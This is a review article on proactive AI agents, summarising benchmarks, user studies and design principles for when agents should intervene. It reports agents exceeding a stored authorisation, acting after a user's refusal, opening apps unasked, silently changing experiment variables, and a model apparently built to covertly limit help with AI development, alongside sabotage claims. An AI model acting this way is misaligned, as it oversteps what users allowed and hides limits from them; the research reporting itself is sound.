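A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the scenarios. Human reviewers checked them and sent 111 back for revision. The model's instructions called for a point when help would be too early and a later point when it would be too late, so the test can't show how often such moments arise in real life. Each response got only one verdict, from an annotator who was not the person in the scenario, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed. The annotators also had similar backgrounds, and other people might want more or less help. But within each scenario, one annotator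 judged all ten models, which makes the comparison between models fairer.

The agents could message the person but could not receive a reply. Asking a question first is often the best choice for an unsure agent, so the lack of replies may have increased the number of premature and excessive actions.

### An invented need

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated Android phone. In its proactive tasks, the agent sees the current time, place and screen, and a log of the user's past actions. The user's actual habits and preferences are in a profile the agent can't read. The agent has to choose whether to act, ask first or stay silent.

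In one case, the user did not want any help, and nothing in the log or on the phone suggested that they did. The agent concluded that the user wanted to shop, opened a shopping app and went to the account page without asking.

Unwarranted interventions were the most common failure for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model in the test overall. They accounted for 60 per cent of its failures on proactive tasks, while missed needs accounted for 20 per cent, trouble operating the phone for 15 per cent and disregarded refusals for 5 per cent. These percentages are based on about 20 failures, 12 of them unwarranted interventions, so they give only a rough picture of one model.

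The nearest equivalent in *HALO* is an action that the annotators marked as irrelevant to the person's need, and they marked only 8 per cent of rejected responses that way. The two results don't conflict, because every scenario in *HALO* contains a real need. An agent that assumes there is always something to do will often be right in those scenarios, but not in everyday life.

In a log, an invented need appears as a task that no earlier event explains and that the user doesn't continue. If the agent opens a shopping app by mistake at three o'clock and the log records only that the app was open, the agent may later treat this as evidence that the user likes to shop at that time. The log therefore needs to show whether the user or the agent performed each action.

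### A real need, acted on too early

Suppose the Lisbon user has asked for leave and is waiting for an answer. The agent sees the searches and the request, concludes that the user is planning a holiday and offers to book the flights. The user wants the holiday but can't commit yet. The log will show a dismissed offer on Tuesday and, after the leave is approved, a booking on Friday. The booking suggests that the agent inferred the user's goal correctly but acted too early.

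Premature help was the most common error in *HALO*, affecting 22 per cent of all responses, almost three times as many as help that came too late. The published figures imply that about 750 of the 1,763 premature responses were also excessive. The overlap makes sense, because an action that commits the user to something does more harm than a reminder if it comes too soon.

The two best models stayed silent in about 30 per cent of their responses, and most of the others in less than 5 per cent. Across all ten models, annotators accepted 74 per cent of silences but only 53 per cent of interventions. At 623 shared moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its overall score was 15 points lower. It gained 6 points from additional acceptable interventions but lost 21 by intervening when silence would have been acceptable.

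But silence can also be a mistake. At 201 other moments given to both models, Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27 points more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B and scored 14 points higher. Qwen3.5-9B had stayed silent in a fifth of all its responses, and nearly half of those silences left somebody without help they needed. Gemini 3.8 Flash was better at choosing when to wait. It ran more search commands before an acceptable silence (16.7 on average) than before an acceptable intervention (14.7).

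### Help that exceeds the user's authority

In one family scenario in *HALO*, a stored authorisation allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 had found the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, presumably because the recipient would find them useful. The annotator accepted Qwen's message and rejected Claude's as excessive.

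Both agents understood the user's goal, which was to have a message sent. An ordinary activity log would show no error, because both messages went out successfully. Finding the mistake requires comparing the message with the authorisation, so the log should store the permission beside the action that relied on it.

Among interventions that came at the right moment but were still unacceptable, 76 per cent of the completed actions went too far, while 53 per cent of the reminders did too little. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by making the agent do less of everything. At one household checkpoint, the acceptable reminder passed on a stored instruction not to pry at a panel and explained how to arrange a service visit. GPT-OSS-20B's reminder suggested freeing the panel and gave no usable contact.

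Annotators accepted 59.0 per cent of reminders from agents that had read something in the database or files, against 40.8 per cent of the rest. Some of that gap arises because better models also search more, but about 9 points remained when the researchers compared reminders at the same moments and adjusted for the model. Because they did not assign agents to search or not to search, the remaining gap doesn't prove that searching improved the reminders. An agent can also find the relevant rule and still break it, as in the "kitchen sneakers" case.

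### A missed need

One of the users in KnowU-Bench is a grandmother who usually opens her browser at home in the morning to check the weather in Beijing. At 8.10 one morning, the agent had access to her past behaviour, the time and her location, but concluded that there was nothing to do, although she would have wanted the forecast.

The log of such a failure shows only the user opening the browser herself. That alone doesn't prove the agent missed anything, since she may enjoy looking up the weather. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) warns against treating every task a person completes as a missed opportunity. It recommends recording when the agent considered helping and decided not to, which would let a developer ask the user about some of those cases.

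An agent that rarely misses a need may also often interrupt people who don't need help. Chen and colleagues therefore measured separately how often an agent acted when it should and how often it stayed silent when it should. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on acting, at 70.8 per cent. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored highest on staying silent, at 73.7 per cent, but acted in only 31.8 per cent of the cases that called for action.

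Agents can also miss needs within a task that the user did request. *π-BENCH* (May 2026) has 100 tasks, most of which begin with a short, incomplete request from one of five simulated users. The tasks contain 524 *hidden intents*, which are requirements the user has not stated but the agent could discover from earlier sessions, from files or by asking. If the agent neither meets such a requirement unprompted nor asks a question that reveals it, the simulated user eventually supplies the information.

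The test gives one score for proactivity, the share of hidden intents that the agent met or asked about, and another for how complete the finished work was:

| Model | Proactivity | Completeness | Hidden intents the user had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0 | 65.6 | 30.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 64.1 | 26.4% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4 | 52.1 | 38.5% |
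| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1 | 60.0 | 47.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1 | 61.6 | 45.9% |

Kimi K2.5 produced more complete work than Gemini 3.1 Pro despite being much less proactive. The finished documents don't show how much the user had to explain along the way, but the conversation log does, because the user keeps adding requirements in later messages. All nine models tested asked about only 8 to 12 per cent of the hidden intents, so they mostly either guessed correctly or waited for the user to state them.

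*π-BENCH* does not penalise unwanted help, so an agent could raise its proactivity score by adding everything a user might want. Annotators in *HALO* would probably have marked this as excessive.

### A preference that the agent ignored

In one of these tasks, a researcher asks for a week's meal plan and states a budget of 20 to 30 yuan. In earlier sessions, the researcher had given body measurements and asked for a table, nutritional values for each meal and fallback options. DeepSeek V3.2 relied almost entirely on the new message, planning around the budget and the food available on campus. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a table straight away but had to be reminded about the nutritional values and fallback meals.

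Both models correctly inferred that the user wanted a meal plan but missed information that would have changed what a good plan looked like. This kind of error is fairly easy to find in a log, because the agent's output contradicts a preference recorded earlier. The developer still has to check that the preference applies to the current task and that the user hasn't changed their mind.

When the researchers removed the earlier sessions, average proactivity in three models fell by 9.5 points but completeness by only 2.5. The history mainly spared users from repeating themselves. *Always-On Agents* reports that recalling a stored constraint without being asked is far harder for agents than answering a question about it, and gets harder as the record grows.

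Sometimes an agent considers a user's preference at first but later stops acting on it. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) gave nine models the same computer tasks for different users. Requests shaped by a particular user lowered the average completion rate from 68.9 to 44.1 per cent, and most of the losses came after the agent had engaged with what the user had raised. Neither showing GPT-6 Astra the user's profile nor requiring it to ask a question closed the gap. The model had trouble applying what the user said throughout a long sequence of actions.

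It isn't always clear whether an agent that ignores a preference has misread the user's goal. In KnowU-Bench, a user asked an agent to post on social media about finishing a difficult software upgrade. This user normally posted only to followers, but the agent made the post public. If the user's goal was to announce the upgrade, the agent understood the goal and chose the wrong setting, but if it was to tell a particular group of people, the agent misread it. Either way, the developer's fix is to have the agent check the user's usual setting before posting.

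### A refusal applied too narrowly or too widely

Another KnowU-Bench user, a developer, received the text message "Hi, this is Bob, my new number". The agent asked whether it should act on the message, and the user refused. The agent then decided the message was spam and blocked the sender, although the user had wanted it to leave the message alone.

After the user refused one action, the agent tried a different one on the same message, apparently because it took the refusal to cover only the first. Checking the log for repeated actions would miss this. A better check would look for any further action on the same matter between the refusal and the user's next instruction.

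Refusals of this kind are hard to study because an agent has to ask before anyone can refuse. Chen and colleagues attribute one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's proactive failures (5 per cent) to a disregarded refusal. The share of refusals after which an agent stopped is more informative: 83.3 per cent for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 75.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Even these models therefore carried on after one in six and one in four refusals, respectively.

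An agent can also apply a refusal too widely, for instance by dropping all help with travel after one dismissed fare alert. *Deep Personalization* points out that this problem can reinforce itself in an agent that learns only from accepted and rejected offers. Each rejection leads the agent to make fewer offers, so it gets fewer reactions that could correct it. The agent seems to be working well because the log shows few alerts and hardly any rejections. The only sign of trouble is that the user starts doing things the agent used to help with.

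How broadly an agent should apply a refusal depends on the user's reason, which the user rarely gives. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests whether agents avoid topics and actions that the user has previously rejected, but the topic of a single refusal could be "hotels in Lisbon", "hotels" or "travel". Tests can also misjudge an agent's response to a refusal. In *PersonaCUABench*, 11.2 per cent of the losses with personal requests were cases in which the user had asked the agent to stop and the automatic checker counted the unfinished task as a failure.

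### Failures of intent and failures of vision

An agent may also understand what the user wants but carry out the request incorrectly. One KnowU-Bench user asked for a case of their favourite cola. The agent chose the right product, but because a case holds 24 drinks, it pressed the quantity button repeatedly, as if it had to add each drink separately. It ran out of steps before reaching the checkout.

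To find out how much failures of this sort matter, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people in China, aged 59 to 84, for *ElderBench* and collected 249 requests they would make of a phone agent. Many described a problem without stating the action, as in "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." The user wanted the volume turned up, but an agent might treat the remark as a question about sound. No model completed more than half of the tasks.

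The researchers examined all 63 failures by one agent, AutoGLM, on 130 tasks in live apps:

| Main cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the request or did not recognise what it was unable to do | 36 | 57.1% |
| Lost track of the plan or of its progress | 21 | 33.3% |
| Made wrong assumptions about the phone, such as which apps it had | 4 | 6.4% |
| Misplaced a tap or produced a faulty action | 2 | 3.2% |

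Poor vision was therefore a minor cause for this agent. But the 57.1 per cent also includes cases in which the agent kept searching for a function that the app didn't have. An agent can do that even when it has understood the request, so the figure is not a measure of misread intent.

A second experiment gives better evidence. Zhan and colleagues rewrote 100 of the requests as short, direct instructions without changing the tasks. AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61, and Qwen3-VL-Flash's from 23 to 46. Since the screens were the same, the original wording must have caused many of the failures. But clearer intentions don't explain all of the gain. Among 18 requests that were already clear, successes rose from 5 to 9 for AutoGLM and from 3 to 7 for Qwen3-VL-Flash, perhaps because the new wording made the necessary steps easier to plan.

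All of these users had asked for something. A proactive agent gets no request, not even an indirect remark about the sound, so misread intentions may account for a larger share of its failures. Zhan and colleagues did not test this.

### Why some tests find too much help and others too little

*HALO* and KnowU-Bench both found that agents intervene too much, and most untrained models in ProAgentBench offered help nearly every time. In OSWorld-Persona, the test in *Deep Personalization*, three models that received only a prompt intervened too little. They responded to 8 to 19 per cent of needs, and offered help at 4 to 9 per cent of the moments when nobody needed it.

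Differences between models can't fully explain the contrasting results, because Qwen3.5-9B was tested in both kinds of test. It intervened in 79 per cent of its responses in *HALO*, but its published scores suggest that it intervened at only about one moment in ten in OSWorld-Persona.

*Base rates* differ between the tests. Users needed help in about half of the cases in ProAgentBench. In OSWorld-Persona, the models hardly ever offered help and were right about 65 per cent of the time, so users must have needed help in between 35 and 40 per cent of cases. These differences affect precision but don't directly affect recall, so they can't explain why recall was 17 per cent in one test and 96 per cent in another.

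The way tests label a need for help explains more of the misreadings. ProAgentBench counted people as needing help when they turned to an AI tool. In OSWorld-Persona, a language model played four characters, ranging from one who wants as much as possible automated to one who wants help only when stuck, and decided when each would welcome help. The agents were not told which character they were serving. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B the character's description, its recall rose from 17 to 43 per cent and its false-alarm rate from 5 to 16 per cent. Many of the needs it had missed therefore depended on the character's preferences about help, which it had no information about.

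Prompts can matter even more. HALO tells the model that it is a proactive personal agent and presents a short series of events chosen to build up to a need, while OSWorld-Persona shows it screenshots of somebody working. In ProAgentBench, Tang and colleagues changed only the prompt, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step about the same kind of cases, and its recall fell from 94.4 to 17.1 per cent. With the new prompt, it offered help at about 35 per cent of the moments when nobody needed it, so the extra reasoning did not make it more discerning.

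Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates an observer's readiness to answer "yes" from its ability to tell two kinds of case apart. The usual measure of that ability is

$$d'=z(r)-z(f),$$

where $r$ and $f$ are again the recall and the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that can't tell the cases apart has a $d'$ of zero. One that responds to 90 per cent of needs and 10 per cent of other moments has a $d'$ of about 2.6. The published results give these values:

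| Test | Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgentBench | GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 86% | 0.7 |
| ProAgentBench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81% | 52% | 0.8 |
| ProAgentBench | Qwen3-VL-8B | 94% | 91% | 0.2 |
| OSWorld-Persona | Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | 5% | 0.7 |
| OSWorld-Persona | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19% | 9% | 0.5 |
| OSWorld-Persona | Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 8% | 4% | 0.4 |

The models in the two tests differed greatly in how readily they offered help, but they were about equally poor at recognising when somebody needed it. This comparison is approximate because the OSWorld-Persona figures are averages over four characters, the tests define a need for help differently, and ProAgentBench deliberately uses situations where no help is needed that resemble situations where it is.

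This suggests that "too much help" and "too little help" are often the same weakness at different thresholds. A developer can quickly move the threshold by rewording the prompt, but the agent will then make more of the other error. If GPT-4o-mini kept its $d'$ of 0.7 but interrupted at only 5 per cent of the moments when nobody needed help, it would respond to about 17 per cent of needs, the same share as Qwen3.5-9B in OSWorld-Persona.

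## Correcting a misreading and preventing the next one

An agent needs better information to reduce both unneeded interventions and missed needs, and often only the user has that information. Users can correct a goal the agent has stated, react to its offers, or say in advance what help they want. All three take some effort from the user, which a proactive agent is supposed to save.

### Showing the inferred goal and the evidence for it

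Bellotti and Edwards argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001) that a system acting on inferences about people has to show them what it has inferred, on what basis, and what it is about to do. They call this *intelligibility*. For example, if a room is too hot but the thermostat dial shows a sensible temperature, the occupant can work out that the air conditioning is faulty. Without a visible dial, the occupant couldn't tell a fault from a wrong setting. Their counterexample is PEPYS, a research system at the EuroPARC laboratory that recorded people's activities, often misinterpreted them, and gave no feedback. One of the two researchers discovered that it had tracked her movements before she volunteered to use it.

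Their essay responded to software like Dey's, in which an application may receive only the conclusion "a meeting is taking place" and so can't show anyone the evidence for it. A proactive agent has the same problem if its memory contains "planning a holiday in Lisbon" but not the searches that suggested it. General user models avoid this by linking each statement to the observations that support it.

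When an agent shows the evidence for its conclusion, the user can correct more than the conclusion itself. Suppose the agent writes, "You seem to be planning a holiday in Lisbon, because you compared fares on three evenings." A user who was comparing fares for a colleague can see that the agent lacks this fact, and can supply it. The agent can then discard anything else it inferred from those searches, such as a preference for morning flights.

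Bellotti and Edwards recommend a different form of user control for each degree of doubt about what the user wants. If the doubt is slight, the system should act and make its action easy to correct. If the doubt is significant, the system should ask the user to confirm the action first. If there is no real basis for a guess, it should offer a choice of actions. They criticise Microsoft Word's AutoCorrect for relying on users to correct its actions afterwards, which left them fighting the same unwanted change repeatedly.

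Offering the user a choice of goals helps only if the right one is on the list. In *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,246 professional developers at work for three days. They used the recordings to build ProCodeBench, which tests whether a model can state what a developer is trying to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model working from the recordings alone, was right 13.6 per cent of the time. When it made five attempts, at least one was right in 24.4 per cent of cases, so a list of its five guesses would have left out the real goal about three times in four.

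GPT-5.4's score rose from 6.6 to 35.6 per cent when it could also search the project's code, although agents that did so used their tools an average of 23 times per prediction. Newer models would probably do better. A language model inferred the "real" goals from the recordings and two experts corrected them, so they did not come from the developers themselves. Still, the results favour searching the available records before asking the user to pick from a list. They also suggest that edits are more useful evidence to show than cursor selections. Removing the developers' edits cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's score to 4.2 per cent, while removing cursor selections, which made up about 40 per cent of all recorded events, lowered it by less than one percentage point.

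In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a writing assistant that showed users the goal it had inferred. Sixteen people used it for a week, and each suggestion began with a sentence about what the writer seemed to be doing. One participant said this made them confident that the rest would be relevant, and another used it to check whether the assistant had understood them. A third found it unnecessary: "I know what I write; I just want to know what goes next." Writers saw the sentence only after opening a suggestion, which they did 42 per cent of the time, so it couldn't correct a misreading that had put them off opening the suggestion.

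An *editable user model* lets users change what the agent has stored about them. *Deep Personalization* recommends controls for inspecting, correcting and resetting this information, and several people who tested its agent wanted more control over what it learned. The paper leaves the design of these controls to future work, so their effect on misreadings is unknown.

Users may not keep what they tell an agent up to date. Bellotti and Edwards cite earlier research in which people were very poor at updating a system's record of them, even one as simple as whose calls they would accept. A user who tells an agent in March that they aren't travelling may forget to change this in May. It seems better for the agent to show users a stored statement when it is about to rely on it than to expect them to visit a settings page.

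### What a dismissal tells the agent

Reacting to an offer takes much less effort than editing a profile, but it gives the agent less information. When a user dismisses a fare alert, the agent may not know whether to drop its guess about a holiday, wait for a better moment or send a weekly summary instead.

A dismissed alert may reveal little about the user's goal. Suppose the agent puts the probability that a user is planning a holiday at 65 per cent, and that users dismiss 60 per cent of alerts when they are planning one and 90 per cent when they aren't. By Bayes' rule, a dismissal then lowers the probability to 55 per cent. During a meeting, when nearly everyone dismisses alerts, the two dismissal rates might be 95 and 97 per cent, and the probability would fall by less than one percentage point.

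Evidence suggests that people turn down help for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) watched seven programmers try an early version of a proactive assistant and found that they often rejected help because they were switching tasks, not because they disapproved of it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, writers ignored 58 per cent of the assistant's 1,100 offers but rated its helpfulness 8.1 out of 10 on average. An agent that counted every ignored offer as a failure would have badly underestimated how helpful they found it.

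Learning from dismissals alone also teaches an agent to stay silent. Suppose an agent makes 20 offers in a week and the user accepts eight and dismisses 12. The agent could have avoided all 12 recorded mistakes by making no offers, but the user would have gone without help eight times. Counting acceptances as successes reduces this bias, but the agent still gets no feedback when it fails to offer help that the user needs.

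### How Coco looks for the needs it missed

Coco, the agent that *Deep Personalization* introduced in November 2026, tries to recover this missing feedback. Its *observer*, the model that reads the screenshots, writes down what has happened, what the user is probably trying to do, whether to offer help, and why. Coco keeps these notes in its memory and periodically condenses them into broader statements about the user. If the observer decides to offer help, a second agent prepares the suggestion and can search the memory for details.

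Coco counts that decision as right if the user engages with the suggestion and as wrong if the user rejects it. When Coco stayed silent, the observer's model looks back through the record for later signs of a need, such as repeating the same operation, getting stuck or turning to a chatbot. If it finds any, it marks the silence as a mistake.

Suppose the Lisbon user copies fares into a note by hand on three evenings, then asks a chatbot to put them in a table. The search might identify the second evening as a time when Coco should have offered a table. To limit hindsight, its instructions require at least three separate observations as evidence, and the need must be one Coco could have inferred at the time. They also tell the model to look for recurring kinds of work, not single typos or error messages.

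For each mistaken decision, the model then writes a corrected version of the observer's notes. Coco uses these corrected notes to update the observer, either by adding rules to its instructions or by training a small set of extra weights.

The backward search can misread people too. Someone who wants a table on Thursday may have been happy to copy the fares by hand on Tuesday, when there were only a few. *Deep Personalization* acknowledges that the search identifies possible opportunities, not confirmed preferences. Users can reject the resulting offers, which gives Coco a chance to correct the error. But the same model makes the original decisions and looks for mistakes in them, so it may overlook the same things both times.

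### OSWorld-Persona: the same recordings for four users

The four fictional users in OSWorld-Persona share the same recordings, so a moment that calls for help for one may call for silence for another. Coco learned from each user's earlier sessions, and the researchers tested it on later ones. With Qwen3.5-9B as the observer, the F1 scores were:

| Fictional user | No adaptation | Given a description of the user | Coco with learned rules |
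|---|---|---|---|
| Automation first | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Eager, hands-on | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Learning-oriented | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Reserved | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

On average, Coco did better than a model that had the description used to create the labels. But nearly all the gain came from two of the four users, and the average false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 25 per cent.

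Much of the improvement may come from learning how often each user wants help rather than when. Coco's average accuracy was 77.6 per cent, higher than both its average recall (49.3 per cent) and its rate of staying silent when help wasn't needed (75.1 per cent). For a single user, accuracy always lies between the other two figures, so the averages must combine users whose needs differed greatly. Coco may have learned to help the eager user almost all the time and the others much less, which would fit these averages. If the eager user wanted help at 68 per cent of moments, a program that always helped would also score 0.81.

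Learning how much help someone wants is still useful, but a simple setting with the options "often" and "rarely" might provide much of the benefit. The published averages don't show how much Coco adds beyond such a setting.

Writing down the inferred goal seems to help the agent as well as anyone who reads it. When the observer gave only a yes-or-no decision, Coco's average score fell from 0.48 to 0.30. The full version did better in five of six such comparisons across three models and both ways of learning.

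### A week with ten users

The researchers also had ten people use Coco on their own computers for a week. To protect privacy, they collected only three counts: suggestions that the user marked as helpful ($L$), suggestions that the user marked as unhelpful or dismissed without opening ($D$), and direct requests for help while Coco was silent ($R$). They used the requests as a stand-in for missed needs, which gives

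$$F_1=\frac{2L}{2L+D+R}.$$

The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. Six of the ten people scored zero on the first day because they marked no suggestion as helpful, but all six later marked some as helpful.

This is encouraging, but the score can rise even if the agent doesn't improve. With five helpful suggestions, five rejected ones and five requests, the score is 0.50. If the user makes no requests, the same suggestions score 0.67. The score also leaves out suggestions that people neither rated nor dismissed, and needs they never mentioned.

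People's habits changed during the week too. When Coco offered to write quiz questions for a participant who was learning new material, she liked the idea and kept using it, and Coco became better at timing these offers. Some of the rise may reflect people learning what Coco was good for. A comparison group using a version of Coco that didn't learn would have helped separate the two effects, but *Deep Personalization* doesn't describe one.

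The best evidence of what Coco learned comes from one of its developers, who used it for a week and then read its rules. By the second day, it had a rule that a visible "TODO" often signals a chance to help. By the fifth, it offered help when the developer was filling in a "TODO" but not when the developer was scrolling through the document to check it. By the seventh, it distinguished between writing new text, when the developer welcomed help, and inserting verified content, when the developer preferred to work alone. These rules are in plain English, so a user could in principle read and correct them, which the version of Coco that trains extra weights doesn't allow.

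### Roles and timing that users set in advance

The writing assistant that Zhang and colleagues tested relied more on instructions than on learning. Participants created "partners" and gave each a role, one or more triggers (a pause, the end of a sentence or a selected piece of text) and a condition for offering help. One participant, for example, created a partner to bring up Indian market scenarios whenever the text turned to India. After a trigger, a language model used the writer's stated goal, the draft and the last 15 seconds of typing to choose up to two partners whose conditions applied, or none.

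Participants planned their partners by imagining the finished piece and the expertise it would require, or by thinking about where they usually got stuck. They left the triggers broad, enabling all three for 57 per cent of the 54 partners, and used the conditions to be more specific. This seems sensible, because a pause can mean that a writer is stuck or that they are thinking well. The responses differed a great deal between triggers:

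| Trigger | Offers | Ignored | Opened only | Asked the partner to edit the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| End of a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

The assistant did best when the writer selected text. Selecting text is close to a request because it shows which passage the writer is concerned with, so the assistant had the least to infer.

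Advance instructions could also have prevented the Lisbon misreading. A user who tells the agent to send fare alerts only for trips in their calendar won't get one for a colleague's journey. But they would also miss alerts for a holiday they hadn't yet entered, and someone has to think of the rule beforehand. Participants used 65 per cent of their partners in only one writing session, so they had to repeat much of this planning for each new piece. Even then, a partner sometimes stayed silent when its creator wanted its help.

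Participants rated timeliness at 7.9 out of 10. All of them worked for one large software company and already used AI for writing. The study had no version without custom partners for comparison, so it shows how people set up such an assistant but not whether doing so reduced misreadings.

Zhang and colleagues also recommend checking the inferred need again just before showing a suggestion. Their assistant took about eight seconds to write one, and by then a writer may have moved on.

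### Proactive programming assistants

Kuo and colleagues tested their revised assistant with 15 professional developers over five working days. It offered to improve their code after they sent the AI a vague request, declined one of the AI's proposed edits, or made a *commit*, which saves a set of changes to the project's history. Developers opened 52 per cent of the 155 offers after commits, 46 per cent of the 35 after vague requests and 31 per cent of the 39 after declined edits. They actively dismissed 62 per cent of the offers after declined edits.

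The researchers conclude that developers are more receptive at natural breaks in their work. That is plausible, but the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered to review the finished work. After a developer declined an edit, it offered more help with that edit, which one participant said felt "like advertisement". The assistant treated the refusal as a sign of an unmet need, and most of the time the developer refused again. Offers that followed vague requests also came in the middle of a task, yet developers opened them nearly as often as offers that followed commits.

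People can open an offer without agreeing with it. Only 27 per cent of participants rated the suggestions as reliable, although 66 per cent said the assistant helped them finish tasks faster. The number of computers on which people used it fell from 18 to 8 over the five days. Engagement rates stayed steady, but that may be because people who disliked the offers had left.

Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to suggested code when the assistant had started the conversation, compared with 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the proactive suggestions fitted the developers' work better. The suggestions may also have been simpler, since people probably start conversations when they have harder problems.

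A controlled experiment gives better evidence about how much of the agent's activity to show. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 people program with three versions of an assistant. The first responded only to requests. The second also offered help and edited code unprompted, but didn't show where it was working. The third added a visible cursor for the AI and let it attach conversations to particular lines of code.

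Participants understood the second version's responses faster than the first's, but the second version disrupted their work and left them less aware of what the AI was doing. The third version caused much less disruption and improved their awareness. It added the cursor and the attached conversations together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. Both show what the agent is doing but not what it has inferred about the user's goal. Even with greater visibility, some participants still felt that they understood their own code less well.

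### Which design principles have support

The studies so far support the five design principles that Jung and colleagues propose to very different degrees:

| Principle | Advice to designers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural alignment | Match help to the level at which the user is working | Little direct evidence |
| Contextual sensitivity | Consider what the situation means to the user | Good evidence that this matters, less that agents can do it |
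| Temporal appropriateness | Choose a moment when help is welcome | Fairly consistent, but few studies isolate timing |
| Motivational calibration | Adjust the strength and form of help to whatever is holding the user back | Almost none |
| Agency preservation | Let users postpone, reject or change what the agent does | The strongest of the five |

Agency preservation has the best support because Oh and colleagues varied only how far an agent went and found that trust fell when the agent exceeded the user's instructions. Participants' comments in the newer studies are consistent with this. Developers found a chat window that opened by itself intrusive and preferred a small notice they could expand. Writers liked tags that faded on their own after 15 seconds. One developer, however, wanted the assistant to move straight to the chat without asking.

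The writing study supports contextual sensitivity because it shows that the same pause can be a time to help or a time to stay silent. The OSWorld-Persona results suggest that information about the person helps an agent decide whether to help, although a language model supplied the labels. Behavioural alignment is plausible, but none of these studies compared help at the right level with otherwise identical help at the wrong level. Developers also wanted different levels of detail, from comments on individual lines to suggestions with no explanation.

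The closest thing to evidence for motivational calibration is one writer's complaint. The assistant phrased its suggestions as questions, which most participants liked because it left the decision to them. But she pointed out that a question about something she had missed was no use if she didn't know the answer. In Jung and colleagues' terms, she lacked the capability to act and needed information rather than a prompt to reflect.

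### When users misread the agent

Users also have to infer an agent's goals from what they can observe, and they can get them wrong in the same way. In November 2026, several people claimed online that Claude was secretly sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, considers the claims unsubstantiated because the people making them had not released full records or repeatable experiments. But they had a reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic had earlier designed its Fable 5 model to limit some help with AI development without telling the user. Anthropic dropped this after criticism.

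Breunig describes how an innocent misreading can look like sabotage. While running experiments with Claude, he would make a passing remark or note a question for later. Claude would then change several variables in the next run without telling him, and he had to track down the changes and repeat the run. He had similar problems with GPT and GLM models. The model had apparently treated a remark as a request, but a user who sees only a spoiled experiment can't tell that from incompetence or malice.

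He largely solved the problem by giving the model written rules for experiments, such as holding the variables fixed and trying one thing at a time. This worked because he knew by then what tended to go wrong. Someone new to an agent often doesn't know which of its default choices to overrule.

Asking the agent for an explanation afterwards is less reliable. It can reveal a forgotten instruction that influenced the choice, but Breunig warns that models almost always apologise to an annoyed user, even when they made a good decision. A reason recorded before the action can't be a response to the user's annoyance, though it may still be incomplete or wrong. It also lets the user correct a misreading before the agent acts on it. If Claude had written "you mentioned the batch size, so I have changed it" before starting the run, the user could have reversed the change with one short reply.
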